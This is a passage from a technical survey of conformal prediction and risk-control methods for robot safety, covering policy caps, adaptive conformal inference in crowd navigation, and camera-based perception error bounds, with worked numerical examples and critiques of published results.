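Engineers don't know how people will respond to the robot, but they do know their own policies. Suppose both the old and the new policy choose actions at random with known probabilities, as PPO policies do during training. The probability of a whole run is a product of the robot's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. If the world responds to a given action in a given state as it did before, the responses cancel. The new policy is then w times as likely as the old one to produce the run, where

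w = the product over all steps of π_new(action | observation) / π_old(action | observation).

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the resulting identity, E_new[loss] = E_old[w × loss], to estimate the risk of a policy that has never driven the robot. Weighted conformal prediction applies the same idea to the threshold, which becomes the smallest C for which

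(total weight of runs with score ≤ C) ≥ (1 − δ)(total weight of all calibration runs + weight of the new run).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary split conformal threshold. The method can account for pedestrians who swerve, as long as the old policy sometimes drove fast and people react to the robot's present behaviour rather than its past behaviour.

Over a long run, however, the weights become extreme. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 600 steps, w is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390. If it is 0.99 at each step, w is about 0.002. A handful of runs can then carry most of the total weight. The new run's own weight is also unknown in advance, so the engineers have to allow for its largest possible value, w_max. Since weights average 1 over runs of the old policy, a finite threshold takes roughly

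K ≥ w_max (1 − δ)/δ

calibration runs. For w_max = 390 and δ = 0.05 this is about 7,400 instead of 19, or seven weeks of deliveries around the clock.

Many robots also stop sampling actions at random after training and always take the policy's most likely action. If the new policy selects a different speed from the old one, it produces runs that the old policy never could, and no weighting of the old runs can represent them.

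### Capping the change in policy

Prinster and colleagues, who presented their method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, let the engineers control the ratio instead of merely measuring it. They start from a safe policy, whose risk is already acceptable, and a new policy that performs better but has not been tested. The combined policy picks each action with a probability proportional to

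min(π_new, c × π_safe),

where c is a cap. Here is an invented example for the delivery robot near a pedestrian, with c = 2.

| Speed | Safe policy | New policy | 2 × safe | Smaller value | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the smaller values divided by their sum, 0.54. A cap near zero gives the safe policy, and a very large cap gives the new policy. The combined policy never takes an action that the safe policy never takes.

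The robot can use rejection sampling instead of computing that sum, which would be impractical with a huge number of possible actions. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, c × π_safe/π_new), and draws again if it rejects the action. In the example, it always accepts "slow" and "medium", accepts "fast" 8 per cent of the time, and needs about 1.9 draws per decision.

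If the engineers estimated the risk of many combined policies from the safe policy's data and chose the highest cap that looked acceptable, they would tend to pick a policy whose risk the data happened to understate. The team that tested ten policies and kept one with a positive bound had the same problem. Conformal Policy Control makes the choice of cap part of the calibration. It starts from the smallest cap and works upwards. At each cap, it estimates the risk as a weighted average of the recorded losses and the new case's loss, which it assumes to be the worst possible. It stops when the estimate first exceeds the risk limit and keeps the previous cap.

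### Why non-monotone risk needed a new proof

An earlier theory, conformal risk control, covered losses that never increase as a setting becomes more cautious. For instance, widening a pedestrian's circle never makes it miss a position it already covered. The proof compares the real procedure with an oracle that also knows the loss in the new case and picks the least cautious setting whose average loss is within the limit. The real procedure assigns the new case the largest possible loss, so its setting is at least as cautious as the oracle's. Since more caution never increases the loss, the real procedure meets the limit too.

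A cap on the policy doesn't behave this way. Suppose that near a pedestrian the chance of coming too close is 1 per cent at slow speed, 10 per cent at medium speed and 2 per cent at fast speed. Medium speed is the riskiest because the robot and the pedestrian reach the same spot together. The safe policy then has a risk of 2.6 per cent, the combined policy in the table 6.1 per cent and the new policy 4.2 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the safe and new policies are acceptable, but the combined policy, which is a compromise between them, is not. The last step of the old proof fails because a smaller cap than the oracle's may carry a higher risk.

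Prinster and colleagues replace that step with two conditions. Every cap below the chosen one must also pass, which is why the search starts at the safe end. The chosen cap must also be stable, in the sense that exchanging one data point for another changes it by only a small proportion s on average. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a risk limit below one half, they prove that

expected risk ≤ limit + (1 − limit) × s.

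With a limit of 5 per cent and s = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 per cent, so even slight instability weakens the guarantee considerably. The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap, which the formula for the combined policy ensures. The proof doesn't require the losses to be smooth, an assumption that would be hard to justify for collisions.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which are impractical to compute once the robot has gone through several policies because they involve every possible order of the data. In practice, the method treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. Its guarantee is marginal and assumes that the distribution of situations the policy faces does not change.

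That assumption fits a robot poorly because each action determines what its camera shows next. Treating a whole delivery as a single action would avoid the problem but bring back the product of 600 ratios. The method would suit a robot better if the policy made only one random choice per delivery, such as its cruising speed.

None of the published tests involved a robot in motion. The "Robot Arm Kinematics" data set is a table of numbers for a regression task. Prinster and colleagues used the related procedure for adjustable losses to limit the share of false claims in a language model's answers to medical questions. In active learning, where a program picks which examples to learn from next, the capped policy kept violations at the 20 per cent target. In a synthetic version of biomolecular design, more than 80 per cent of the uncapped policy's proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting that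 share to levels above 60 per cent slightly improved the final designs, probably because the program wasted fewer trials. A wasted trial on a computer does little harm, so such a high limit is reasonable there, but it would be unacceptable for driving near people.

### From average risk to the chosen policy's risk

Conformal Policy Control gives only a marginal guarantee, so *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for the stronger guarantee that the chosen policy exceeds the limit with probability at most β.

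The method starts with a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the risk of each from past data. It computes the weights by rescaling the rows and columns of a table of action probabilities until each sums to 1, which approximates the sum over all orders of the data. It then adds a margin to the estimated risks, chosen to be large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all the candidates at once. To set this margin, it multiplies each data point's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and uses the 1 − β quantile of the recorded totals as the margin. Any candidate whose estimated risk plus margin is within the limit may be used. If there is none, the system uses the safe policy.

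The margin covers all the candidates together, so the guarantee holds whichever one is selected, even if the risk doesn't rise or fall steadily along the list. But the theorem is asymptotic. It holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds and gives no bound after, say, 50. It also requires every policy to give every action at least some fixed minimum probability. The delivery robot would therefore have some chance of driving at full speed beside a pedestrian, unless the engineers removed that action from its options.

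The method had the lowest risk of those compared in experiments on breast-cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a safety quiz for language models. The policy learned from data it had collected itself only in the first two experiments. Guo and colleagues used a fixed series of models for the quiz and no policy updates in a fourth test, on medical answers. They leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning to future work.

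### Changing the plan in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2025 method relies on a limit to how strongly people react to the robot, and needs no action probabilities. The robot fixes its whole list of commands before it sets off. The method assumes that if no command changes by more than d, then at every step a pedestrian with the same intentions will be within b × d of where they would otherwise have been. This is a Lipschitz assumption, and b is the sensitivity. Such a change of plan can therefore increase any forecast error by at most b × d.

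The method works in episodes:

1. Start with a radius r large enough to be safe, such as 2 m, and plan a route that keeps clear of it.
2. Carry out the plan many times and record the largest forecast error in each run.
3. Compute a threshold q from these errors, using the calibration-conditional version with Hoeffding's correction.
4. Choose a new radius that is at least q + b × (largest change in any command), plan with it, and return to step 2.

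Step 4 contains the circularity in miniature, because the change in the commands depends on the new radius. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. There is also a formula, for a planner whose commands change by at most L for each metre of radius. With κ = b × L, the condition becomes

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r|,

and if κ is below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q ≤ r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise. For r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.3, the new radius is 1.08 m. It includes 0.28 m for reactions that nobody has observed yet. If q stays the same, the next radius is 0.86 m.

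The theorem guarantees that each new plan has the required coverage with confidence 1 − β, and is as safe as required if the planner finds a solution. Over 20 episodes with β = 0.05, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so the engineers can't be confident that every episode was safe. Using β = 0.0025 reduces the total to 5 per cent. With 1,000 runs per episode and a 90 per cent target, this only raises the level for q from 93.9 to 95.5 per cent. The radius also converges, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3, but safety in each episode doesn't depend on this.

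The first test is a simulated car that passes a pedestrian, who moves away as it approaches. The forecast deliberately ignores this reaction. The radius shrank and settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at its 90 per cent target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated in each episode but left out the added margin, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54, and coverage was again near zero. These results show the circularity clearly, but the forecast was wrong because the pedestrian kept away from the car, so a pedestrian outside the circle wasn't necessarily in danger.

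The worst-case theory is much too pessimistic for this example. Even if the car and pedestrian never come closer than the required 0.8, the paper's formula gives a sensitivity b of about 190. If the planned path touches the forbidden circle, enlarging the circle by 1 forces the path to move by at least 1, which takes a change of at least 0.2 in some command. Multiplying 190 by 0.2 gives a κ of at least 38, but the update formula is valid only when κ is below 1. The method can therefore work here only with a much smaller estimate of the sensitivity, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow to be made from data. The planner may also have no finite L, because the best route can switch from the left side of a circle to the right when the circle grows by a millimetre.

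In the second test, a drone flies among five others that follow learned policies. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m within five updates, and the drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Coverage stayed above 90 per cent and there were no collisions. The simpler methods had no collisions either, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The test used κ = 0.6, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. It also calibrated a radius for each of the five drones separately and took the largest. Each drone may leave its circle in 10 per cent of runs, so the probability that all five stay inside could be as low as 50 per cent. Calibrating one radius on the largest error among all five would have avoided this.

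### Controllers that react during the run

A fixed list of commands severely restricts a robot that should respond to what it sees. The 2026 extension by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues covers controllers that choose each command from the current state. The uncertainty now concerns the robot's own motion, and the score is the model's largest error during a run. The controller uses the margin derived from this score in a barrier condition, to stay in a safe region, or in a Lyapunov condition, to steadily shrink a measure of distance from a target state. The episodes work as before, with a sensitivity that describes how much changing the controller can increase the model's error. In the worst case, this sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the run.

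They tested the barrier version on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs per episode, κ = 0.3 and a 90 per cent target. The margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 in about two episodes.

| Method | Runs with model error inside the margin | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate, no added margin | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with added margin | 99.8% | 100% |

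The added margin restored the coverage that the theorem needs, but the robot was equally safe without it. In a second test, the controller had to bring a pendulum upright with an inaccurate model. The controller failed without a margin, but a margin calibrated once was enough. Both results suggest that the circularity often does little harm in practice, though the constructed example shows that engineers can't count on this.

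### What engineers can check on a real robot

Some of these assumptions are easy to check. Engineers can read a policy's action probabilities from its network, establish that the starting policy is safe by testing it, and roughly estimate the stability s by leaving out data points and repeating the calibration.

The limit on distribution shift is harder to justify. Engineers can use runs of the new policy to show that the shift is larger than they assumed, but showing that it is smaller takes many runs, which they could use for calibration instead. They can bound the shift in advance only when they know its cause, as with the box that started 1 cm away.

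The sensitivity to a change of plan is harder still to estimate, because it compares how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would respond to two different robot plans. We can replay that encounter in a simulator but not on a street. The sensitivity may not even be finite. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a robot moving at 1.20 m/s but waits for one moving at 1.21 m/s, a change of 0.01 m/s in the robot's speed shifts the pedestrian's position by several metres. An estimate from recorded data will miss this jump unless the recordings include robot speeds on both sides of the switch.

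Engineers can avoid all these assumptions for a finished policy by freezing it and testing it on fresh runs, in which people react to the policy that will be used. The repairs matter earlier, when a new policy has to drive among people for the first time and no data about it exist. The cap is the most practical repair at that stage because it limits the change in behaviour through quantities that the engineers control. Even a fresh certificate goes out of date as people get used to the robot and start to step in front of it. Adaptive conformal inference, the method Zhou and colleagues used, can track this drift, but with a weaker guarantee.

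## Coverage averaged over time

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on how far the data may shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) develops the method for sequential forecasts, where each outcome is known before the next forecast. The method enlarges its prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them slightly after a success. It guarantees only the long-run share of misses.

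### The update rule and its proof

The engineers still choose a target miscoverage level δ, say 0.05. At each step, however, the robot computes its threshold from past errors using a working level δ(t), which changes as follows:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. A lower level gives a larger circle around the predicted position. One miss offsets 19 successes, so the level holds steady when one forecast in twenty misses.

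Adding up the updates over T steps gives

δ(T+1) − δ(1) = γ(Tδ − number of misses),

which rearranges to

miss rate − δ = (δ(1) − δ(T+1)) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows because the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level drops below 0, the circle is infinite, so the forecast cannot miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the forecast must miss and the level falls. With a starting level of δ = 0.05, the miss rate is therefore within (0.95 + γ)/(γT) of the target.

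This proof involves no probabilities. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, including ones that the robot's own driving provokes.

For γ = 0.01, the miss rate over a 600-step delivery is guaranteed only to be within 0.16 of the target. Over 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, it is guaranteed to be within 0.01. In the first delivery, the miss rate cannot exceed the target by 0.16, because the level starts at 0.05 and can fall by at most 0.06, which allows at most six misses more than the expected 30. But the level can reach its maximum after about three deliveries without a miss, and the next 600 steps can then contain up to 132 misses, or 22 per cent.

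A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the circles erratic. With γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers the level from 0.05 to below zero, which makes the circle infinite. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to forecast stock-market volatility with a coverage target of 90 per cent. A fixed level clearly failed on four of the twelve stocks they examined, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to the target on all twelve.

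### A miss at every near-collision

Suppose each delivery has 57 quiet seconds followed by three seconds in which someone darts towards the robot. The forecasts are off by exactly 0.1 m at every quiet step and by more than 0.5 m at every dangerous one. If the circle covers all 570 quiet steps and misses all 30 dangerous ones, the miss rate is exactly 5 per cent.

The update rule can produce this result. During the quiet steps the working level rises from 0.05 to 0.335, and the 30 misses bring it back to 0.05. The level stays above the share of large errors in the record, so the circle's radius stays at 0.1 m throughout. The same thing can happen in every delivery, so that every delivery contains a miss. A whole-run guarantee at 95 per cent would rule this out.

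Real forecast errors vary, so the rule would also miss on some quiet steps, and the level would stay nearer 0.05. Six misses in a row would then make the circle infinite. But the robot can check a one-second forecast only a second later, so it would have about 1.6 seconds of bad forecasts before the larger circle took effect. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than 2 m in that time.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes this as a weaker guarantee, suited to unknown and possibly large shifts where other extensions of conformal prediction no longer apply.

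### Training a policy with adaptive circles

*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot to cross a simulated 12 × 12 m area with 20 people who ignore the robot and often change direction. A network predicts each person's next five positions, and each prediction has its own adaptive radius with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The update rule adjusts the radius directly instead of a working level. With a step size of 0.1, the radius grows by 9 cm after a miss and shrinks by 1 cm after a success. Three rules with different step sizes run side by side, and the program picks one at random, favouring those that have done best.

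The policy network receives the radii along with the predicted positions. The radii also determine a safety cost, which measures how far the robot intrudes into the circles around each person's next two predicted positions, or into a fixed 25 cm margin around the person's current position. PPO maximises the reward subject to this cost averaging no more than about 16 cm of intrusion per run. The cost can give feedback at every step, whereas a limit on collisions gives none until the run is over.

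Yao and colleagues compared several versions on 1,250 test runs, averaging over three trained policies per version. In a harder test, one person in five could move at up to 2 m/s, while the maximum in training was 1.5 m/s.

| Version | Collisions | Collisions with rushing people | Time to goal, ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radii | 7.3% | 25.8% | 12.9 s |
| Radii as input | 5.9% | 23.0% | 13.4 s |
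| Radii as input, fixed penalty for intrusion | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.5 s |
| Radii as input, limit on collisions | 5.7% | 17.3% | 19.9 s |
| SoNIC: radii as input, limit on intrusion | 2.9% | 12.8% | 17.5 s |

Giving the policy the radii as an input improved results by only about as much as they varied between training runs. The limit on intrusion helped far more, though it made the robot about a third slower. None of these versions used fixed radii, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. SoNIC's collision rate more than quadrupled among rushing people. The update rule pushes forecast coverage back towards 90 per cent in any crowd, but it doesn't bound collisions.

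Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, also tested the method on people walking in groups. It collided in 5.7 per cent of runs, compared with 16.9 per cent for a policy that received the radii only as an input. They then ran their policy outdoors on a small wheeled robot without further training. The 2024 paper attributes some failures there to the perception system, which sometimes did not detect a person.

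### Acting on the circle during a run

A simpler approach is to keep two policies and switch between them. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a fast policy and a safe policy for a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. A network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, and an adaptive margin allows for error in the prediction. If the prediction plus the margin indicates danger, the safe policy takes over.

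Their rule adjusts the margin directly and assumes the errors are bounded. With a step size of a tenth of the largest error, any period contains at most 11 more misses than the target share allows. This makes the car safe only if the safe policy is what they call "eventually safe", meaning its risk becomes low if it stays in control for long enough. Slowing down might lower the risk by making other vehicles easier to predict.

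They trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and then allowed speeds up to 50 m/s. Runs ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average. The switching policy lasted 34.9 seconds, partly because it drove at 25 m/s instead of 36. But at the same collision frequency, it drove faster than a version that switched based on the prediction alone. A policy trained with the margin as an extra input lasted only 20.1 seconds. As with SoNIC, the uncertainty estimate was more useful in an explicit rule or constraint than as an input alone.

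An adaptive margin can also protect a robot that is still learning how it moves. In *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) combine such a margin with the kind of barrier condition described earlier, aiming to learn from few runs. At the start of each episode, the method draws one model at random from those that fit the data so far and plans as if it were true. This technique, called Thompson sampling, leads the robot to try actions whose effects are still uncertain. A filter then enforces the barrier condition with the margin added. To keep the computation fast, the model is a linear combination of fixed features that approximates a Gaussian process, a more flexible model whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points.

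In one simulation, a point-shaped robot had to stay outside a circle of radius 0.6. Over ten learning processes of 50 episodes each, its closest approach averaged about 0.007 outside the circle. With the filter but without the margin, the robot hit the obstacle. The method needs some safe runs to start from. The paper's theorem, like the 2026 theorem on barrier conditions discussed earlier, gives a safety probability for each step, which adaptive updates cannot guarantee.

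In a crowd, adaptive circles can grow so large that the robot has no acceptable path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight simulated pedestrians whose behaviour differed from the training data. With plain adaptive inference, the prediction sets repeatedly became infinite and the robot reached its goal in only 20 per cent of runs. With two variants that kept the sets finite, the robot reached its goal in every run and took half as long, but it collided in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for plain adaptive inference.

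CoCoNav plans a path with penalties for entering the circles, then checks whether the path actually stays clear of them. If it doesn't, the robot checks a list of alternatives such as slowing, turning or stopping. If none passes, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of steps with too little clearance is at most

δ + share of steps with no certified action + share of steps with an untracked person + r(T).

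The bound therefore rises by ten percentage points if the robot has no certified action in a tenth of its steps. The last term shrinks slowly. With the relevant tuning constant set to 1, it is still about 0.25 after 600 steps and 0.17 after 10,000.

### When misses differ in harm

The standard update responds in the same way to a forecast that is 1 cm outside its circle and to one that leads to a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their update replaces miss(t) with

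loss(t) = miss(t) × (1 + β × harm(t)),

where harm is 0 if the robot stayed within its safety limits and otherwise rises to at most 1 with the size of the violation. By the same summing argument, the average loss approaches δ.

The planner chooses only actions whose predicted safety margin is at least the conformal threshold, so every violation implies a miss. The loss is at least 1 at every violation, so violations occur in at most a fraction δ of steps in the long run. The loss is also at least β times the harm, so the average harm is at most δ/β. With δ = 0.1 and β = 100, this bound is 0.001.

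The method assumes that the planner can always find an acceptable action, if necessary a backup such as emergency braking. This assumption is demanding after a serious violation. With a step size of 0.01, one violation with a harm of 0.5 lowers the working level from 0.1 to about −0.41. The level then takes about 410 successful steps, or 41 seconds for the delivery robot, to return to zero, and until then the planner must use the largest possible margin.

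Wu and colleagues tested the method with a planner that uses learned models, rather than with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In one simulation, a car in a valley earns a better score for going faster, which conflicts with its safety limits. These results are from single runs of 10,000 steps. A lower task cost is better.

| Update | Target δ | Steps with a violation | Average harm | Task cost (thousandths) |
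|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

At the same target δ, the cost-aware update had about a quarter as many violations as the standard update. But the standard update with a stricter target did better on all three measures, so the cost-aware update's advantage at the same target may come mostly from extra caution. The cost-aware update is still useful when engineers want to tolerate frequent minor violations while keeping the average harm low. It doesn't support complex temporal-logic formulas.

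### When an average is enough

A guarantee of average coverage over time is reasonable when conditions drift, the robot operates for long periods, and a single miss does little harm. A brief intrusion into someone's personal space is one such miss, provided a separate emergency stop prevents contact. A delivery company might reasonably limit the share of time its robots spend too close to people, since the annoyance adds up over thousands of deliveries.

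Coverage averaged over time is the wrong guarantee for "always stay at least 0.5 m away" if a single violation can injure someone. The engineers then need a bound on whole runs, and can use adaptive circles as an extra precaution. If they can't assume that deliveries are exchangeable, they can at least score each delivery by its largest error and update the level once per delivery. With the same settings as before, at most 36 of the first 600 deliveries would then contain a miss, and quiet seconds could no longer offset dangerous ones. The engineers still wouldn't know the probability of a miss in the next delivery, and the robot would respond to a change only after a delivery ended.

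Either way, the robot has to observe where people actually went. If its camera never detects a person, the robot records no miss and the circles don't grow.

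## Bounding the error of camera-based state estimates

The delivery robot's formula uses distances in metres, as do the shields, monitors and planners built on it, but the robot's camera supplies only pixels. A network can learn to estimate the distance to a person from a colour image of 800 × 600 pixels, which contains 1.4 million numbers. But engineers can't derive the network's error from a model of the camera, because there is no tractable equation for computing the image from the state. They can still measure the error on images taken from known positions and design the rest of the robot to tolerate it.

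### Truth plus error

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, write the network's output as

estimate = true quantity + perception error.

This holds by definition, since the error is the difference between the estimate and the true state. It is useful because it doesn't involve pixels. Engineers can use ordinary control theory to prove that a controller works for every error up to 0.2 m, and that controller will then work with any camera and network whose errors stay below 0.2 m.

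They still need a limit on the error. Dean and colleagues assume that it grows by at most S metres for each metre between the robot and the nearest position in the training data. But errors also push the robot away from those positions, which can cause larger errors. Suppose an error of one metre can push the robot at most G metres off course. Let R be the largest error at the training positions, and D the distance from them that the robot would reach even with perfect perception. Then

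error ≤ R + S × distance from the data,

distance from the data ≤ D + G × error,

and substituting the second line into the first gives

error ≤ (R + S × D)/(1 − S × G),

provided S × G is below 1. (The printed theorem leaves out the S in front of D, apparently by mistake.) For example, with R = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D = 0.3 m and G = 1.5, the error is at most 0.23 m. If S were 0.7, S × G would be 1.05, and nothing in this argument would stop the errors from growing.

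Dean and colleagues tested controllers designed to meet such a condition on a simulated vehicle with a dashboard camera. These controllers kept the vehicle close to the training data, while two standard controllers designed without the condition drove it away from the data until the position estimates failed. *Seeing is Believing*, by Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, extends this work from linear to nonlinear motion, with error bounds that depend on the state.

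The decomposition leaves out several difficulties. It assumes that the network produces an estimate, but a network that fails to detect a person gives no distance to correct. Dean and colleagues also assume that the image depends only on the state, so a change in lighting must be treated as part of the state or as extra error. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The error must also be a number, so perception that outputs a label or a set of possible states, as in the shield of Scarbro and colleagues, must be handled differently.

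The controller must also act on the estimate, but many learned policies map images directly to actions. Engineers can still use the decomposition with such a policy if they add a safety filter that has its own distance estimate and checks the policy's actions regardless of how the policy chose them.

### From an error bound to a safety margin

Suppose the robot's distance estimates are off by at most 0.2 m. To guarantee that it stays at least 0.5 m from a person, the robot must keep the estimated distance at 0.7 m or more.

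This can block a route. If two people stand 1.2 m apart in a corridor, a robot with perfect perception may pass between them, 0.6 m from each. A robot that needs 0.7 m on each side must wait for a gap of 1.4 m. The docking requirement is affected even more. The robot must get within 0.2 m of the dock, so it can be sure it has docked only if its estimated distance is exactly zero. In practice, engineers would add a contact switch.

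The margin also adds to the one for forecasts. With the 0.83 m forecast radius from the 19 calibration deliveries, the robot would have to stay 0.5 + 0.83 + 0.2 = 1.53 m from each forecast position. Engineers can usually reduce this distance by calibrating on the total error, the distance between a forecast made from camera images and the person's true later position. They then need only one threshold, so they don't have to divide δ between two.

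With a barrier condition, the error margin lowers the robot's speed limit throughout its approach, not only at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the person stands still, and let h be the true distance minus 0.5 m. One common condition limits the robot's approach speed, in metres per second, to h. At an estimated distance of 1.2 m, the limit is 0.7 m/s if the estimate is assumed exact. If the estimate may be off by 0.2 m, h could be as low as 0.5, so the limit drops to 0.5 m/s. The robot then stops at an estimated distance of 0.7 m.

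Yang, Pappas and colleagues put a conformal bound into this kind of condition in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023). Calibration at a known position shows how far the estimate may be from that position, but in use the robot has only the estimate, so they want a bound that holds at every position. They lay a grid over the workspace, take repeated readings at each grid point, compute a conformal threshold for each point and use the largest. They add an allowance for positions between grid points, based on how fast the readings and the estimates can change.

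This takes a great deal of data. For a 10 × 10 m hall, a grid with steps of 10 cm in position and 10 degrees in heading has 360,000 points. Even 19 images at each point would require 6.8 million images with known positions, for a single arrangement of people and furniture.

The robot also moves between estimates. Yang and colleagues choose a total margin Δ that is larger than the error bound, and require a new estimate before the robot can move by the difference between the two. If the delivery robot approaches people at up to 1 m/s and takes ten images a second, it can move 0.1 m between images, so it needs Δ = 0.3 m and a clearance of 0.8 m.

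The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. The car measured its surroundings with 64 laser beams, and every reading contained random noise. The error bound was 0.34 m, with a permitted miss rate of 25 per cent. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car avoided the walls in 93 with the margin and in 16 without it.

The theorem contributes little to this result. It guarantees safety with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ over m updates. With Δ = 0.35 m and a top speed of 1.4 m/s, the car needs a new estimate about every 0.007 seconds. After 20 updates, or a seventh of a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is down to 0.3 per cent. A 95 per cent guarantee over 600 updates again requires δ to be about one in 11,700, and therefore roughly 11,700 or more readings at every grid point.

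### A different bound for each region

A single bound for the whole workspace has to cover the place where perception is worst. If glare from a window causes errors of 0.6 m at one end of a corridor, the robot must keep an extra 0.6 m of clearance everywhere, even where its errors are only 0.1 m. The time weights of Cleaveland and colleagues help only if the robot always reaches the window at about the same time.

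*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into M regions. For each calibration run, a region's score is the largest perception error while the robot was in that region. The method splits the permitted miss probability δ equally among the regions, and each region's error bound is the conformal threshold for a miss probability of δ/M. All the bounds then hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ.

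More regions allow tighter local bounds but leave each region a smaller share of the permitted miss probability, δ. With δ = 0.05 split equally, three regions need at least 59 runs through each region, and seven need 139. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) also let the shares differ. In an invented example with two regions, raising coverage at the dim end of the corridor from 97.5 to 99 per cent might widen the bound there from 0.10 to 0.11 m. Lowering coverage at the window end from 97.5 to 96 per cent might shrink the bound there from 0.60 to 0.45 m. The total permitted miss probability is still 5 per cent.

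A genetic algorithm chooses the regions, which are boxes defined by cuts along each coordinate. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, each with equal shares for its regions, and keeps the better half. It then makes new candidates by mixing pairs of those it kept and changing some cuts and shares at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds. A candidate scores badly if its bounds are wide in places the robot visits often. Early steps count more toward the score because an early error affects every later step. As with the time weights, the final bounds come from separate runs.

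The bounds then go into a reachability calculation, which needs exact equations for the robot's motion and its controller. Starting from a set of possible states, a program called Verisig computes every estimate the bounds allow, every action the controller could take in response, and every state that could follow. The real run stays within these reachable sets if all the errors stay within their bounds, and the probability that they do comes entirely from the calibration.

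If a reachable set overlaps two regions, the program must follow each part separately with its own bound, so the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore limit the number of branches. Verisig represents each branch as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. When the limit is exceeded, the program groups branches whose centres are close together, replaces each group with the average of its polynomials, and widens the interval until it covers every member. The merged set still contains all the possible states, but also some that the robot could never reach.

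### Results against time-based bounds

Both papers use mountain car, a standard test in which a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, and Waite and colleagues give the controller the true speed. With one bound for the whole valley, their widest reachable set was 0.939 units, more than half of the 1.8-unit range of positions. Using seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203, and using seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm reduced it to 0.115. With time-based bounds, the width was 0.225.

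These reachable sets cover only starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, whereas the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over that wider range. If every miss fell in the fifth of starts that the sets cover, a quarter of the runs from there would break their bounds, so the calibration guarantees only 75 per cent for those starts. Calibrating on runs from the narrower range would avoid the problem.

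Geng and colleagues added a racing car, also at one-tenth scale, that takes a corner using laser readings. Its perception errors are largest near the corner. The table compares the state-based and time-based versions with the smallest reachable sets. Set size is the sum of the widths over 90 steps for mountain car and the total area over 50 steps for the racing car.

| System | Bounds | Size of reachable sets | Guaranteed distance from wall | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
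|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Seven regions | 4.360 | – | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car | Time-based | 5.508 | – | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | Nine regions | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | Time-based | 2.469 m² | 19.8 cm | 94.6% | 196 h |

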